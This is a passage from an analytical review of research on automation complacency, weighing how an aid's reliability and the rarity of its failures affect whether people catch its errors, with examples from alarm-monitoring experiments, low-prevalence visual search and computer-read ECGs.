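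The next table uses that value for several experiments. The margins of error apply to a detection or acceptance rate near 50%, and the first row assumes that the researchers split their participants evenly.

| Group | People | Failures each | Equivalent independent observations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues (1993), constant high reliability | 6 | 20 | 18 | ±23 points |
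| Onnasch and colleagues, 93.75% alarm | 13 | 3 | 24 | ±20 points |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results*, each group | 28 | 8 | 72 | ±11.5 points |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 73 | 1 | 73 | ±11.5 points |

Comparisons between groups are even less precise. In the 1993 study, the difference between the two constant reliability levels had a margin of error of about 30 points. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people with a more transparent aid followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% in the control group. This nine-point difference is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 26-point increase to an eight-point decrease.

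### Reliability or rarity?

Raising an alarm's reliability usually changes other things too. In the MATB, raising reliability from 56.25% to 87.5% also lengthens the average time between failures from about a minute and a half to five minutes, and gives people less practice in recognising them. Either change could make people miss more failures, even if they never thought about how reliable the alarm was.

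Even without automation, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

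*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly.

An example shows why people might do this. Suppose ten of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, and a screener misses 10% of the weapons and stops 10% of the harmless bags. The screener misses one weapon and stops 99 harmless bags. If the screener demands more evidence before stopping a bag, and so misses 35% of the weapons, signal detection theory implies that the screener will stop only about 1.5% of the harmless bags. That means missing three or four weapons but stopping only about 15 harmless bags. The change is an improvement only if missing a weapon is less than about 34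 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag. At an airport, missing a weapon is surely worse than that.

The same reasoning applies to an aid's mistakes. They are as common as the targets in a standard search experiment if the aid is right half the time, but as rare as the targets in many experiments on rare signals, most of which use rates of 2% to 5%, if it is right 98% of the time. We should therefore expect people to miss a larger share of the better aid's mistakes even if automation had no special effect on people.

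It is uncertain how much of this effect carries over to alarms. Older research on vigilance also found that people miss signals more often when they are rare, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A gauge fault that lasts ten seconds is somewhere between the two.

Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets if they learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the MATB procedure that Prinzel describes, a missed fault simply disappears, so rarity may have a weaker effect there. The search studies may also exaggerate the effect of rarity, since smaller ones reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

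In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This sounds much like complacency, but the study compared only how often targets appeared, not how reliable an aid was.

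Whether a remedy works can also depend on how rare the target is. Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters* that people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when detection software for mammograms is wrong. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings about such software reduced false alarms whether cancers were common or rare, but reduced misses only when cancers were common. A laboratory test with frequent cancers would therefore have overstated how useful the warnings are in real screening, where cancers are rare.

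### Experiments that could separate the causes

A busy system can be very reliable and still fail every few minutes, so researchers could vary reliability and the rarity of failures separately.

Suppose three groups each monitor gauges for five hours, about as long as Bailey and Scerbo's participants did, with an alarm that never sounds when nothing is wrong.

| Group | Faults flagged | Faults missed | Reliability | Average time between failures |
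|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, 90% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| Busy, 98% | 490 | 10 | 98% | 30 minutes |
| Busy, 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 6 minutes |

Most experiments compare only the two busy conditions, in which reliability and the number of failures change together. Adding the quiet group gives each explanation a different prediction:

| What affects detection | Expected result |
|---|---|
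| Reliability | Both 90% groups catch the same share of failures, and the 98% group catches less |
| Rarity of failures | Both groups with ten failures catch the same share, and the group with 50 catches more |
| Frequency of alarms | Both busy groups catch the same share, and the quiet group differs |

With a ρ of 0.3, about 35 people per group would be enough to tell a detection rate of 50% from one of 30%. The testing would take 525 hours, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a study. If several causes acted together, the results would be harder to interpret and the study would need more groups.

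Testing a group with no alarm would also help. This group would watch for the same ten faults as the busy 98% group, at the same moments, but without the 490 faults that the alarm flags. If they missed as many of the ten, the rarity of these faults would be enough to explain the misses.

Manzey and colleagues came close to holding the number of failures fixed when they varied how many correct diagnoses came before the wrong one. They found no significant difference in how often people accepted the wrong diagnosis, but with so few participants, the longer run of correct diagnoses could have raised acceptance by 12 percentage points or lowered it by 16.

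Another approach is to give everyone the same aid and vary only what they hear about its reliability, so that any difference would come from their beliefs. Gegoff and colleagues changed both the description and the aid's real reliability, but they kept 90 of the 120 missions identical. Those 90 must include all 12 missions on which the more reliable aid made mistakes, because otherwise the two aids could not have matched so often. Comparing responses on just those 12 missions would rule out the possibility that one aid's mistakes were easier to spot.

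In visual search, researchers have already separated the effect of how rare targets are from the effect of how rare they seem. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed some targets. People then found more of the rare targets, although these were no more common than before. A similar experiment with alarms could show how much people's errors depend on how often they think the alarm fails, rather than on how often it does.

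### Few experiments count both kinds of error

Many experiments measure omission errors or wrong decisions, but few count both omission and commission errors in the same people at several levels of reliability.

| Experiment | Levels of reliability | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and Scerbo | 3 | Yes | No |
| Onnasch and colleagues | 4 | Only combined with ignored alarms | No |
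| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman | 2 | No | Only as inaccurate decisions |
| Gegoff and colleagues | 2 | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | No | Only as inaccurate decisions |
| Dell'Acqua | 3 | No | Only by inference |
| Skitka and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Lyell and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* | 3 | Yes | Partly, as false alarms that people did not detect |

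The last experiment is the only clear example with three levels of reliability and both kinds of system error, though there may be others. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, which has several of the same authors, the ratio was about 2. These results fairly consistently suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. But each person in the three-level experiment supervised all three levels at once, which limits what it can show about reliability.

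Two levels of reliability are too few to show how errors change as reliability increases. Errors could rise steadily, jump at some point, or peak in the middle, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts for recruiters. Onnasch and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for comparing mostly extreme levels, which leaves the range between them unexplored.

A full test of a highly reliable aid would take a long time. If an aid is right 99% of the time, a person needs 2,000 cases to see ten misses and ten wrong recommendations. At 15 seconds per case, roughly the time people took with the aid Gegoff and colleagues tested, this would take more than eight hours per person.

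### Students and professionals

Most participants have been students who learned the task shortly before the experiment. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis on degrees of automation had participants who were not students. In two of those four, air traffic controllers and airline pilots did tasks close to their own jobs.

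Jamieson and Skraaning add their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Across the five experiments, the correlations between the degree of automation and routine performance were −.82, 0, 0, 1 and 0. They see little sign of the pattern from the meta-analysis, and doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks can predict performance in complex work. Five experiments can't rule out a modest effect, and these varied how much the automation did rather than how reliable it was. Still, findings about reliability may not carry over to professionals any better than findings about the degree of automation.

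Some older research did test pilots. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reports that participants in one study caught fewer than 40% of engine malfunctions when the monitoring was automated, and that pilots caught fewer than 60%. Gawron calls the research comparing automated with manual control "both sparse and contradictory". In some simulated landings, pilots missed a fault only when they were controlling the affected axis of the aircraft by hand, but in simpler tracking tasks, people noticed failures faster when they were in control.

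How often people miss a failure can depend heavily on the kind of failure. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 autopilot failures (18%) when the autopilot simply stopped working, but only 5 of 216 (2%) when it made the aircraft drift. Experiments that always use the same pointer on the same gauge therefore can't show how often people would miss the varied failures of a system in real use.

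### Evidence from working systems

To study the effect of reliability outside the laboratory, researchers need data on both how often a system fails and how often people catch its failures, but these data are scarce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these rates don't measure how people respond when an aid fails.

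Computer-read electrocardiograms provide better data because experts can reread the same recordings later. The electrocardiogram figures in *Black Box Warning* appear to come from *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004). Two later studies allow a comparison: *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) and *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019).

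| Study | Setting | Computer diagnoses that were wrong | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% of affected patients |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 10% | 8%, including missed diagnoses |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

The second and third studies found similar rates of wrong diagnoses but very different rates of correction. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, because Bae and colleagues included 119 cases where the computer missed atrial fibrillation and some corrections that came from a repeat computer reading. If all 17 uncorrected errors were false diagnoses, doctors would have left 17% of the false diagnoses uncorrected, still far below the other study's 47%. Lindow and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors are less skilled at reading ECGs. When these doctors consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist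 corrected the diagnosis in all nine cases.

Some doctors might have made the same mistakes without the computer. Lindow and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which hospital doctors interpreted 57% of a set of ECGs correctly on their own, and 48% when they also saw a wrong computer diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by only nine percentage points, even though doctors who saw it were wrong more than half the time. The field studies don't measure doctors' accuracy without the computer, so they can't show how many of the uncorrected errors the computer caused.

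Comparing different diagnoses by the same software could be a better test of how reliability affects doctors. In the Swedish clinics that Lindow and colleagues studied, the software was wrong in 7% of its diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and 34% of its diagnoses of atrial flutter, a related disorder. If reliability makes doctors less critical, they should accept a larger share of the wrong fibrillation diagnoses than of the wrong flutter diagnoses. Researchers would still have to allow for how hard each kind of error is to spot.

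Failures are also much rarer in these clinics than in most experiments. The 89 wrong diagnoses came from 31 health centres over six months, or about one per centre every nine weeks. An individual doctor would see one even less often. A participant in the MATB with the 87.5% reliable alarm sees a failure every five minutes.

An employer could get more data by planting known failures in a working system and counting how many of them people catch. But people who know that their employer plants failures may catch more than they would in a system left to fail on its own. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), known test targets with feedback reduced misses of rare targets, apparently by making targets seem more common.
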